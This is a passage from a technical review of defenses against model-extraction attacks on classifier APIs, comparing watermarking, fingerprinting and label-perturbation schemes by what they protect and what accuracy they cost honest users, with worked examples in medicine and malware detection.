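Entanglement clearly helps, but the watermark is weakest on the harder tasks and the deeper network. The average drop in performance of 0.81 points reported in the abstract is measured against a victim with an ordinary watermark, so the drop compared with an unmarked victim could be larger.

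According to Jia and colleagues, fewer than 100 queries are enough to claim ownership of even the CIFAR-10 surrogate with 95% confidence. A test at that level can wrongly flag about one in twenty models that were not stolen. Meeting DAWN's far stricter standard would take about 1,200 queries, if the answers are independent and a model that was not stolen gives the target label 10% of the time.

The watermark withstood several attempts to remove it. When Jia and colleagues pruned the neurons that ordinary images rarely activate, the watermark's success rate fell below 20% only after the surrogate had lost more than 40 points of accuracy. They also tested an attacker who knew the trigger pattern and the settings but not the two classes, and who trained the surrogate to separate triggers from ordinary images again. On Fashion-MNIST, this reduced the success rate from 48.8% to 22.8% when the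 attacker guessed the wrong pair of classes and to 6.3% when the attacker guessed the right one. There are 90 possible pairs with ten classes, and Jia and colleagues argue that training a model for each would defeat the purpose of stealing. But this attacker might find the pair with much less computation by adding the pattern to images from each class and checking which ones an ordinary surrogate mislabels.

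A thief can also leave the watermark in place and refuse to answer suspicious queries. On Fashion-MNIST, an outlier detector caught 99.9% of the triggers, although its false alarms lowered the accuracy of the thief's service by 7 points.

### MEA-Defender, and what happens with hard labels

Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MEA-Defender*, make their triggers out of ordinary images. For CIFAR-10, they paste part of a picture of an aeroplane onto a picture of a car and train the victim to call the result a "bird". An attacker who copies the classifier has to learn what aeroplanes, cars and birds look like, so the surrogate already knows every feature in the trigger. The watermark part of the training loss is

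β₁ · [KL(f(x_w), f(x_a)) + KL(f(x_w), f(x_c))] + β₂ · L(f(x_w), bird)

where f is the victim, x_w is a trigger, and x_a and x_c are pictures of an aeroplane and a car. KL, the measure of difference between distributions that MeCo also uses, pulls the victim's output for the trigger towards its outputs for both source classes. The last term pulls it towards "bird". These aims conflict, so the training algorithm adjusts the weights to balance them.

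A further term trains the victim to label other mixtures of aeroplanes and cars as one of those two classes. Without it, the victim labelled 51.7% of such mixtures as birds, which might reveal the watermark to a thief who experiments with mixed pictures. Adding the term reduced this to 5.3%.

Lv and colleagues claim a theft when the success rate is above 30%. In their main tests, the attacker received full scores, and every surrogate passed this threshold. Three attacks on CIFAR-10 gave rates of 84% to 98%, and three on a face classifier gave 59% to 96%. The rates were 73% on news articles and 68% on spoken commands. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, leaving out the KL terms reduced the surrogate's rate from 76% to 27%.

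The watermark does not survive when the attacker receives only labels, a limitation that Lv and colleagues tested and reported. They explain that the watermark works by changing the shape of the decision boundary, and that labels contain less information about the boundary than scores do. They add that most watermark designs assume the attacker receives scores, because extraction from labels generally produces worse surrogates. That gives a provider with a label-only API little reassurance, since MixMatch produces accurate surrogates from labels alone.

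Lv and colleagues place EWE among the designs that assume the API returns confidence scores, so its success rates may not apply to a label-only API. DAWN doesn't have this problem because it embeds its watermark by returning wrong labels to some of the attacker's queries.

### Testing the designs side by side

*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested four watermarks on CIFAR-10: EWE, MEA-Defender, margin-based watermarking and Blend. Margin-based watermarking (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains the victim to keep the chosen label even when a trigger image changes, which pushes the decision boundary away from the trigger. A surrogate that copies the boundary only roughly should then still give the chosen label. Blend is an ordinary backdoor that mixes a pattern into images.

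The attacker sent 25,000 queries, drawn from a small set of task images and a large set of ImageNet photographs. Xiao and colleagues then tried to remove each watermark from the surrogate using their own method. A victim model without a watermark had 93.6% accuracy.

| Watermark | Victim's accuracy | Mark in surrogate | Mark after removal | Surrogate's accuracy, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
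| EWE | 92.0% | 99.7% | 5.9% | 89.2% → 88.5% |
| MEA-Defender | 85.9% | 99.2% | 4.8% | 82.2% → 81.4% |
| Margin-based | 73.8% | 10% | 2% | 71.3% → 71.1% |
| Blend | 93.6% | about 40% | 2.8% | 90.0% → 88.8% |

The margin-based watermark has only ten triggers, and the surrogate gave the chosen label to about one of them, as expected by chance. The victim also lost almost 20 points of accuracy because the method doesn't work with data augmentation, the usual practice of training on shifted and flipped copies of each image. Blend preserved the victim's accuracy, and more of its watermark carried over to the surrogate than the toy example would suggest.

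Xiao and colleagues don't say whether they trained their surrogates on scores or labels. Scores seem more likely, because a rate of 99.2% for MEA-Defender would otherwise contradict what Lv and colleagues found with hard labels.

The three papers also disagree widely about EWE on CIFAR-10. Jia and colleagues found a watermark success rate of 18.74% in the surrogate, Xiao and colleagues found 99.7%, and Lv and colleagues found 3.4% when the surrogate had a different architecture from the victim. Part of the gap comes from the victims. After subtracting the rate for an unmarked model, the success rate was only 25.7% in Jia's victim, compared with about 82% in Xiao's. For a surrogate with the victim's architecture, Lv and colleagues report 18.74%, which they probably took from Jia's paper. That figure excludes the rate for an unmarked model and MEA-Defender's doesn't, so the comparison favours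 MEA-Defender.

### Removing a watermark from the surrogate

An attacker who has a surrogate can change its weights freely. No scheme in the *SoK* review of watermarks by Lukas, Jiang and colleagues withstood combined attacks. Xiao and colleagues argue that the usual removal methods are still a poor test of entangled watermarks, because removing features that the task shares with the watermark damages both.

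Their own method exploits how earlier watermarks are built. EWE, MEA-Defender and Blend all alter ordinary images and give the altered versions a new label, so the victim must have a boundary between the ordinary and altered images. The attacker fine-tunes the surrogate on correctly labelled task images and on strongly distorted copies with random labels. This scrambles the regions where triggers are likely to lie, without the attacker ever seeing a trigger. The method also pushes the last layer's weights away from their old values.

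As the table shows, this reduced every watermark to below 6% and lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The attacker needs labelled images for the task, in this case 2,500, or 5% of the victim's training set. That many is fairly easy to collect for everyday photographs but harder for medical scans.

Three of eight earlier removal methods could already remove EWE from surrogate models, although Xiao and colleagues write that all eight fail against entangled watermarks. Their conclusion rests mainly on tests with victim models, but surrogates matter more after extraction. On EWE surrogates, the three methods reduced the share of triggers given the chosen label to between 5.3% and 10.2%, and lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.1 points. An unmarked model gave that label to 17.5% of the same triggers, so a watermark test would not have identified these surrogates as stolen.

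A real attacker would have more trouble choosing the settings than the researchers did, because measuring the success rate requires the triggers, which the attacker doesn't have. In tests on marked victims, the mildest distortion left between 31% and 91% of the EWE mark in place. The strongest left at most 4% in every run and lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points, so a cautious attacker could choose strong settings and accept that loss.

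### Class-feature watermarks

For Xiao and colleagues' own watermark, the provider collects pictures from several unrelated classes and trains the victim to give them all the same label. The trigger set for the CIFAR-10 victim was 150 photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes. Because these triggers are not altered task images, the distorted copies that the removal method uses should be less likely to land near them.

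The provider then fine-tunes the victim with two extra terms in the loss. One increases entanglement, which the paper defines as

RE = min over layers l of |cos(w_l, t_l)|

where w_l and t_l are layer l's average outputs for the triggers and for the task images. A value near 1 means that the two averages point in almost the same direction at every layer. Xiao and colleagues prove for a linear model that extraction fails to copy behaviour whose outputs are at right angles to those the attacker collects, and they take the smallest cosine in a deep network as the bottleneck. The other term keeps the triggers close together along the directions in which extraction distorts the network's features most.

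The next table shows results for ActiveThief, the attack that left less of the watermark in the surrogate. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and ImageNette is a set of ten ImageNet classes.

| Task | Victim's accuracy, unmarked → marked | Mark in surrogate, before → after removal | Surrogate's accuracy, before → after removal | Same test on an unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
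| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% → 93.3% | 88.0% → 74.7% | 85.9% → 87.3% | 12.0% |
| CIFAR-20 | 81.6% → 81.3% | 81.3% → 64.7% | 71.4% → 72.2% | 6.7% |
| ImageNette | 88.1% → 85.4% | 83.3% → 73.3% | 85.3% → 84.5% | 11.4% |
| Encyclopedia text | 98.2% → 98.0% | 94.3% → 80.6% | 91.4% → 91.5% | 15.4% |
| Spoken commands | 97.4% → 97.0% | 94.0% → 79.4% | 96.3% → 94.6% | 8.7% |

This mark survived far better than the others, and on four of the five tasks it lowered the victim's accuracy by less than half a point. According to the abstract, at least 70.15% of the mark remains after extraction and removal, but the CIFAR-20 figure is lower. Removal also made three of the surrogates slightly more accurate, presumably because it trains them on correctly labelled task images. An attacker with such images therefore has little reason not to try removal.

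These rates count two labels as matches, the watermark's class and one other. Xiao and colleagues added the second because they noticed that removal tends to move some of the triggers together into one other class. They argue that the provider can predict this class because its features vary in the direction most opposed to the watermark's class. But counting two labels makes a chance match more likely. After removal, EWE, MEA-Defender and Blend scored 16% to 23% on this measure, about the 20% expected by chance when two of ten labels count.

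After removal, 56% to 73% of the class-feature mark's triggers still received the chosen label. On CIFAR-20, the figure was 56%, or 84 of 150 triggers. If a model that was not stolen gave that label one time in five and its answers were independent, a result this high would occur less than once in 10²¹ tests. But the 150 pictures come from only four ImageNet classes, and a model that mislabels one picture of a class will often mislabel the rest the same way, so the evidence is much weaker than 150 independent answers would be.

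Entanglement may not be the main reason this mark reaches the surrogate. In one CIFAR-10 test without the entanglement term, RE was only 0.04, yet the surrogate still gave the chosen label to 68.7% of the triggers. Perhaps a victim trained to give one label to ten kinds of unfamiliar picture also gives it to many other unfamiliar pictures. The attacker's queries included ImageNet photographs, so the API's answers would then train the surrogate to do the same. If so, the mark could pass through hard labels better than MEA-Defender does, but an attacker who sends only task images would mostly avoid it. Nobody seems to have tested either case with labels alone.

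Xiao and colleagues tried ten removal methods on CIFAR-10 surrogates, and the two-label rate stayed above 72% each time. They don't report fine-tuning the surrogate on unrelated photographs with random labels, the most obvious adaptation of their own attack. They also don't train a second surrogate from the first, the method that erased most of DAWN's wrong labels.

### False claims of ownership

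All these tests assume an honest accuser. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines a dishonest one, who builds inputs that an innocent model also labels as the claim predicts. For example, the accuser could train several classifiers, alter photographs of cats until every classifier labels them "lorry", and register the photographs as a trigger set. Adversarial examples that fool several models often fool others, so a competitor's independent model may also label the photographs "lorry".

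Early registration, which DAWN requires, doesn't prevent this. Any scheme is vulnerable if the accuser supplies the inputs and the judge only counts matching answers, and a low threshold makes it more vulnerable. Under MEA-Defender's 30% threshold, the accuser only needs to fool the innocent model on about three triggers in ten.

A judge could test the triggers on several independently trained models and reject those that produce the claimed label too often. This would also catch honest mistakes. Jia and colleagues treat 10% as an upper limit for an innocent ten-class model, but the unmarked model in Xiao and colleagues' tests gave EWE's chosen label 17.5% of the time. The judge could also require the accuser to register the procedure and secret key that generate the triggers, and then rerun the procedure, which would make it harder for the accuser to hand-pick convenient inputs.

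As a safeguard, Xiao and colleagues allow a claim only if the similarity between the triggers and the task data is above 0.98 on a scale of 0 to 1, because very distant pictures can produce false matches. This protects against accidents more than fraud, since adversarial examples are usually very close to ordinary images and would pass easily.

A thief may also add a second watermark to a stolen model and claim to be the owner. Xiao and colleagues tested this with class-feature watermarks on CIFAR-10. The owner's mark stayed at 92.7% or higher, while the thief's reached between 10% and 62.5%. Since both marks can be present at once, the judge must rely on which was registered first. Lv and colleagues propose another test. The true owner can produce a model with only the owner's mark, while a thief who can't remove that mark can only produce a model with both.

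### Testing a suspect without a watermark

Fingerprinting tests a suspect model without changing the victim or the labels it returns, so customers lose no accuracy and the provider can use it on a model already on sale. The provider looks for inputs on which the victim and its copies agree but independent models don't, such as adversarial examples close to the victim's decision boundary. It then compares the suspect's answers on those inputs with the victim's. A copy trained only on hard labels can share the victim's errors, as Papernot and colleagues' attack on MetaMind showed. But independent models share some errors too, especially if they trained on the same public data, so the provider must show that the suspect agrees with the victim more often than they do. This is easier with a watermark, because the provider can choose an answer that an independent model would be unlikely to give.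 A dishonest accuser could also fabricate evidence that looks just like a fingerprint made from adversarial examples, so a judge would need to test the fingerprint on independent models too.

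## How much accuracy do honest users lose?

Fingerprinting doesn't reduce accuracy for honest users because the provider never changes a label. Most other defenses change some of the labels that honest users receive. How much accuracy those users lose depends on how many of their labels the defense changes and how reliable the original labels were.

### From altered labels to lost accuracy

Suppose a defense alters the answers to a share f of honest queries. If the victim is right on a share a of those queries without the defense and a′ with it, overall accuracy falls by

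loss = f · (a − a′)

Suppose a filter like Adaptive Misinformation returns false labels for 5% of honest inputs. It picks inputs with low scores, so the victim model might have been right on only 60% of them. If the false labels are never right, a′ is 0 and accuracy falls by 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 percentage points. The loss is less than 5 points because the model would have mislabeled the other 40% anyway.

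Random flipping near the boundary, as in BDPL, is less costly per query. With two classes, flipping a wrong label makes it right. If q is the flip probability, a′ = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q, and the loss becomes

loss = f · q · (2a − 1)

Suppose 10% of honest inputs lie in BDPL's zone and the victim model is right on 70% of them. At ε = 1, BDPL flips each answer in the zone with probability 0.16, and accuracy falls by about 0.6 points. At ε = 0.01, the probability is just over 0.46 and accuracy falls by 1.9 points. The second setting changes about 4.6% of all answers, but accuracy falls by less than that because 30% of the changes correct a mistake.

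A changed label therefore reduces accuracy most where the victim is reliable. At ε = 0.16 and Δ = 1/8, the version of BDPL without a fixed zone flips 12% of labels at a distance of 1 from the boundary, where a victim might be right 99% of the time. Customers with such inputs would lose almost 12 percentage points of accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that this version left over 80% of labels unchanged when ε was above 0.15, and that varying ε changed this share by 35 percentage points.

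DAWN uses a hash to choose which inputs to mislabel, so the victim's accuracy on those inputs, a, is the same as its overall accuracy. Mislabelling 0.109% of queries lowers accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points. Raising the rate to the 1.4% needed to watermark a MixMatch surrogate would lower the accuracy of a 90% accurate victim by about 1.3 points.

### The reported figures side by side

Arrows run from the undefended figure to the defended one. Surrogate figures are accuracy unless the table says otherwise.

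| Defense and source | Task, attack and API output | Honest users | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Misinformation, Kariyappa and Qureshi | Flowers-17, Knockoff Nets, scores | 98.2% → about 91% | 14.3% with the defense |
| Adaptive Misinformation, Tang and colleagues | 200 bird species, Knockoff Nets, labels | 82.2% → 81.2% | 49.1% → 27.3% |
| Adaptive Misinformation at τ = 0.9, *Black-Box Dissector* | CIFAR-10, Black-Box Dissector, labels | 91.6% → 85.1% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
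| Ensemble of Diverse Models, Kariyappa and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Knockoff Nets, labels | Loss under 0.5 points | 73.6% → 55.0% |
| *MISLEADER* | CIFAR-10, DFMS-HL, labels | 94.9% → 95.5% | 84.7% → 71.0% |
| *MISLEADER* | CIFAR-100, DFMS-HL, labels | 76.7% → 78.2% | 72.6% → 55.8% |
| BDPL at ε = 0.01, Zheng and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ActiveThief near the boundary, labels | Over 90% of labels unchanged | Agreement falls by 2.7 points |
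| MDP, Yan and colleagues | Query flooding | At least 84% of answers correct | 50% to 60% |
| DAWN, Szyller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Knockoff Nets, scores | Loss of 0.03 to 0.5 points across tasks | 88.3% → 88.4% |

The victim models, attacks and measures differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the defenses. Measuring the accuracy loss for MDP would also require the accuracy of the same models without a defense.

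The BDPL figure measures what Zheng and colleagues call utility, which is how closely the API's answers match the victim's own labels, whether or not those labels are correct. In a two-class task, changing 10% of labels on inputs where the victim is right 70% of the time lowers accuracy by 4 points.

Utility also gives a rough estimate of how many queries fall in the zone. If each label in the zone flips with probability 0.46 and 20% of all labels change, about 43% of the queries were in the zone. On the mushroom, census and social-survey tasks, utility settled above 80% for every model except a logistic regression on census data, where the zone apparently covered more than two fifths of the queries.

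Honest users may lose less than this, though. Zheng and colleagues say they measured utility on test data, but they also report that utility took up to 20,000 queries to settle. BDPL treats every query the same way, so the share of changed labels should stay constant for a steady stream of honest queries. Perhaps the figures include some of the attacker's queries, which move closer to the boundary as the attack goes on.

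*MISLEADER* is the only defense in the table that made the service more accurate. The protected service averages the scores of three networks, while the undefended baseline is a single network. Averaging networks usually improves accuracy even without a defense, so an ordinary ensemble of three would be a fairer baseline. On digits, accuracy rose by 0.02 percentage points, from 98.91% to 98.93%, which is far less than the variation between runs.

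MISLEADER's protection is also weaker when the API returns only labels. On CIFAR-10, surrogates lost 8 to 14 points of accuracy against a labels-only API and up to 47 points when the attacker used scores. On CIFAR-100, another defense, DNF, gave honest users slightly higher accuracy than MISLEADER did, at 78.7%, and held one of the three labels-only surrogates to 53.0%, compared with 55.8% under MISLEADER.

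In the same tests, MeCo's reported accuracy loss is 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100, consistent with the loss of under 1.5 points that its designers report. However, the researchers may have copied all their MeCo figures from the designers, because the surrogate accuracies they list for MeCo under DFMS-HL match the designers' own to the decimal.

### Low costs and strong protection at different settings

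Kariyappa and Qureshi claim that Adaptive Misinformation reduces accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%, and that it lowers surrogate accuracy by up to 49.3% compared with Prediction Poisoning. These figures come from different settings and shouldn't be combined, because the second is from the Flowers-17 test, where the defended victim's accuracy was only about 91%.

The defense lowered the flower classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 91%, which raised the share of wrong answers fivefold, from 1.8% to about 9%. Each false label can remove at most one correct answer, so the defense must have returned false labels for at least 7% of honest customers' photographs.

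In the *Black-Box Dissector* tests on CIFAR-10, honest users lost less than half a point of accuracy only at the mildest threshold, τ = 0.5. At that setting, the Knockoff Nets surrogate lost 0.3 points and the Black-Box Dissector surrogate lost 0.5. At τ = 0.9, honest users lost slightly more than the Black-Box Dissector surrogate did, as the table above shows.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a larger loss can be acceptable. In one experiment, an attacker used 15,000 queries to raise agreement from 90% to 97%. BDPL cancelled this gain but lost 11% of utility. They consider this trade-off clearly worthwhile because the attacker wasted 15,000 queries, while the defense spoiled only about 1,500 answers.

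The attacker pays for the 15,000 queries only once, at a total of $15 to $30 by the prices Orekondy and colleagues cite. But if utility measures what honest customers receive, the defense changes their answers at the same rate for as long as it is on, even when nobody is attacking.

### Plotting users against attackers

Xian and colleagues proposed a way to show both sides of this trade on one graph. For labels, they define the server's utility as

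1 − (1/n) · Σ 1{yᵢ ≠ ỹᵢ}

where yᵢ is the victim's true label for query i, ỹᵢ is the label the API returns, and the sum counts the differences. The adversary's utility is the surrogate's agreement with the victim on test inputs. Each pairing of a defense with an attack becomes a point, with the server's utility on the horizontal axis and the adversary's on the vertical one. The set of points is the adversary-benignity curve. Below the 45° line, the API's answers match the victim more often than the surrogate does, which favours the provider.

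Two simulated examples show that sacrificing more accuracy doesn't always give more protection. In both, the victim model separates two classes with a flat boundary in three dimensions, and the API returns some wrong labels in regular bands.

- When the queries were spread evenly around the boundary, the server's utility was 0.86 and the adversary's was 0.92.
- When the queries came mostly from one side and the bands were wider, the server's utility was 0.98 and the adversary's was 0.90.

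Honest users lost seven times as much accuracy in the first example as in the second, yet the surrogate was better. Xian and colleagues explain that the false labels in the first example lay symmetrically on both sides of the boundary, so they did little to move the surrogate's boundary. In the second example, the false labels enlarged the smaller class and shifted the surrogate's boundary out of place.

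A weak attack also produces a point below the line, so such a point doesn't prove that the defense works. In *Black-Box Dissector*, the Knockoff Nets surrogate agreed with an undefended CIFAR-10 victim on 75% of test images. The server's utility is 1 without a defense, so this point is already well below the line.

A more informative measure is the number of points the surrogate loses for each point that honest users lose. This ratio is one along the 45° line. In Tang and colleagues' tests of Adaptive Misinformation with labels only, it was about 22 for the Knockoff Nets surrogate on birds and between 2.5 and 3.5 on the other three tasks. At τ = 0.9 in *Black-Box Dissector*, it was 3.0 against Knockoff Nets and 0.95 against Black-Box Dissector. These ratios are only approximate because they use accuracy where the framework uses agreement. They still suggest that the same defense can have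 a favorable ratio on one task and a poor one on another.

Xian and colleagues also treat the contest as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses queries to make the surrogate as accurate as possible, knowing that the provider will choose the most damaging defense from a fixed set. To solve the problem, the researchers had to let the API return scores rather than only labels. In a two-dimensional test with 48 possible defenses, the attacker's queries gradually moved out of the regions with false labels. In a test on telling the digits 2 and 8 apart, almost all the points ended up above the 45° line.

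Honest users don't appear in that problem. Nothing penalises the provider for wrong answers, and in the two-dimensional test the provider settled on a defense that, by the researchers' own account, probably flips the most labels. The objective in *MISLEADER* does include them:

U(honest users) − λ · U(attacker)

Both terms measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the trade-off between them. With λ = 0.1, the provider gives up one percentage point of agreement for honest users only if the attacker loses at least ten.

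### Which users bear the loss

An average can hide a large loss of accuracy for a small group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter falsifies the answers to 5% of honest queries to a medical classifier, and that the classifier's original answers to 60% of those queries were right, as in the first example. Suppose also that 95% of the images come from the type of scanner used in training and 5% from a newer one.

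| Source of images | Share of queries | Labels falsified | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scanner | 95% | 3% | 1.8 points |
| Newer scanner | 5% | 43% | 25.8 points |
| All queries | 100% | 5% | 3.0 points |

The provider sees accuracy fall by 3 points, but a clinic with the newer scanner loses more than a quarter of its correct answers. Accuracy could fall as sharply for rare diseases or unusual birds, because a classifier tends to give low scores to things it has seen few examples of. Adaptive Misinformation makes no allowance for this. Kariyappa and Qureshi write that when an input looks out-of-distribution, "the user is considered to be malicious".

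Standard tests would miss much of this loss because they don't reflect how customers' data drift as cameras, seasons and products change. Kariyappa and Qureshi represented honest users with held-out images from the same collection as the training data, and *MISLEADER* measured accuracy on clean test images.

Mei and colleagues' tests of an energy detector give some evidence that detection gets worse when honest queries drift. When the honest queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier came from a different photograph collection, a threshold that still accepted 95% of them let through 58% of CIFAR-100 photographs instead of 35%. The detector evidently rated the drifted images as less familiar. Keeping the original threshold would have falsely flagged more than 5% of them, and loosening it would have protected the model less.

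Training on outliers can make the problem worse. The ImageNet outliers that Kariyappa and Qureshi used for their CIFAR-10 victim include many photographs of cats, dogs and lorries, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. Unless the provider removes these photographs, the victim learns to assign low confidence to ordinary pictures of its own classes from other sources, which new customers are likely to send.

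*MISLEADER* doesn't filter queries, but it could also reduce accuracy for honest users whose images resemble an attacker's. It simulates the attacker's queries by cropping, tilting, recolouring and greying the training images, and trains the defended model to be hard to imitate on these altered images. A customer with a badly framed or black-and-white photograph sends much the same kind of image. Averaging three networks may keep the answers accurate, but a test on clean images can't confirm that.

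With MDP, loyal customers lose the most accuracy, because the noise grows as a client's queries reveal more. In the earlier example with 10% of inputs in the zone, the loss would rise from 0.6 points for a new client to 2 points for one who had reached the limit. DAWN spreads its errors most evenly, but some therefore fall on clear, easy images.

### What a false label does in medicine and security

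A defense can make confidence scores less precise without changing the top class, and even very imprecise scores can show a customer that the model is unsure. Returning a false label changes the answer, and customers of an API that returns only labels cannot see how confident the model was.

Engineers normally use out-of-distribution detectors to prevent mistakes on unusual inputs. Kariyappa and Qureshi note that the detectors can flag these inputs for further examination or human intervention. Adaptive Misinformation instead returns a false answer when an input is flagged. Honest users with unusual inputs, such as patients whose scans need a second look, are therefore the most likely to receive deliberately wrong answers.

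Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, but doctors don't. Zheng and colleagues name disease diagnosis and malware detection as typical two-class tasks. Suppose BDPL at ε = 0.01 protects a diagnostic model used on 10,000 patients. As before, 1,000 of them fall in the zone, and the model is right on 70% of these, sick and healthy alike. If 300 of the 1,000 are sick, the model finds 210 of them without the defense. With it, the expected number falls to about 154, so the 1.9-point loss in accuracy includes about 56 more missed cases, along with about 130 more false alarms.

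Hospitals often tune a model to miss as few sick patients as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Flipping labels undoes this tuning. A model that caught 95% of the sick patients in the zone would catch only about 53% after the flips, because a flip probability of 0.46 makes its labels there nearly random, however it was tuned.

In malware detection, the flips can help a hacker get malicious files past the detector without training the surrogate they would otherwise need. A malicious file in BDPL's zone has a 46% chance of passing as harmless. If the hacker submits five variants from the zone, the chance that at least one gets through is over 95%, because BDPL's cache returns the same answer only for exact repeats and each variant's label is randomized separately. The hacker still has to find the zone, and altering a file while keeping it working may be difficult.

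Adaptive Misinformation could fail similarly on a new family of malware. If the detector correctly labels it "malicious" but with a low score, the filter may change the label to "harmless", the only other label available.

A provider in these fields could decline to answer flagged queries instead of returning false labels. An honest customer would then know to ask a human expert, but an attacker would also know which queries to discard and could train the surrogate only on correct labels.
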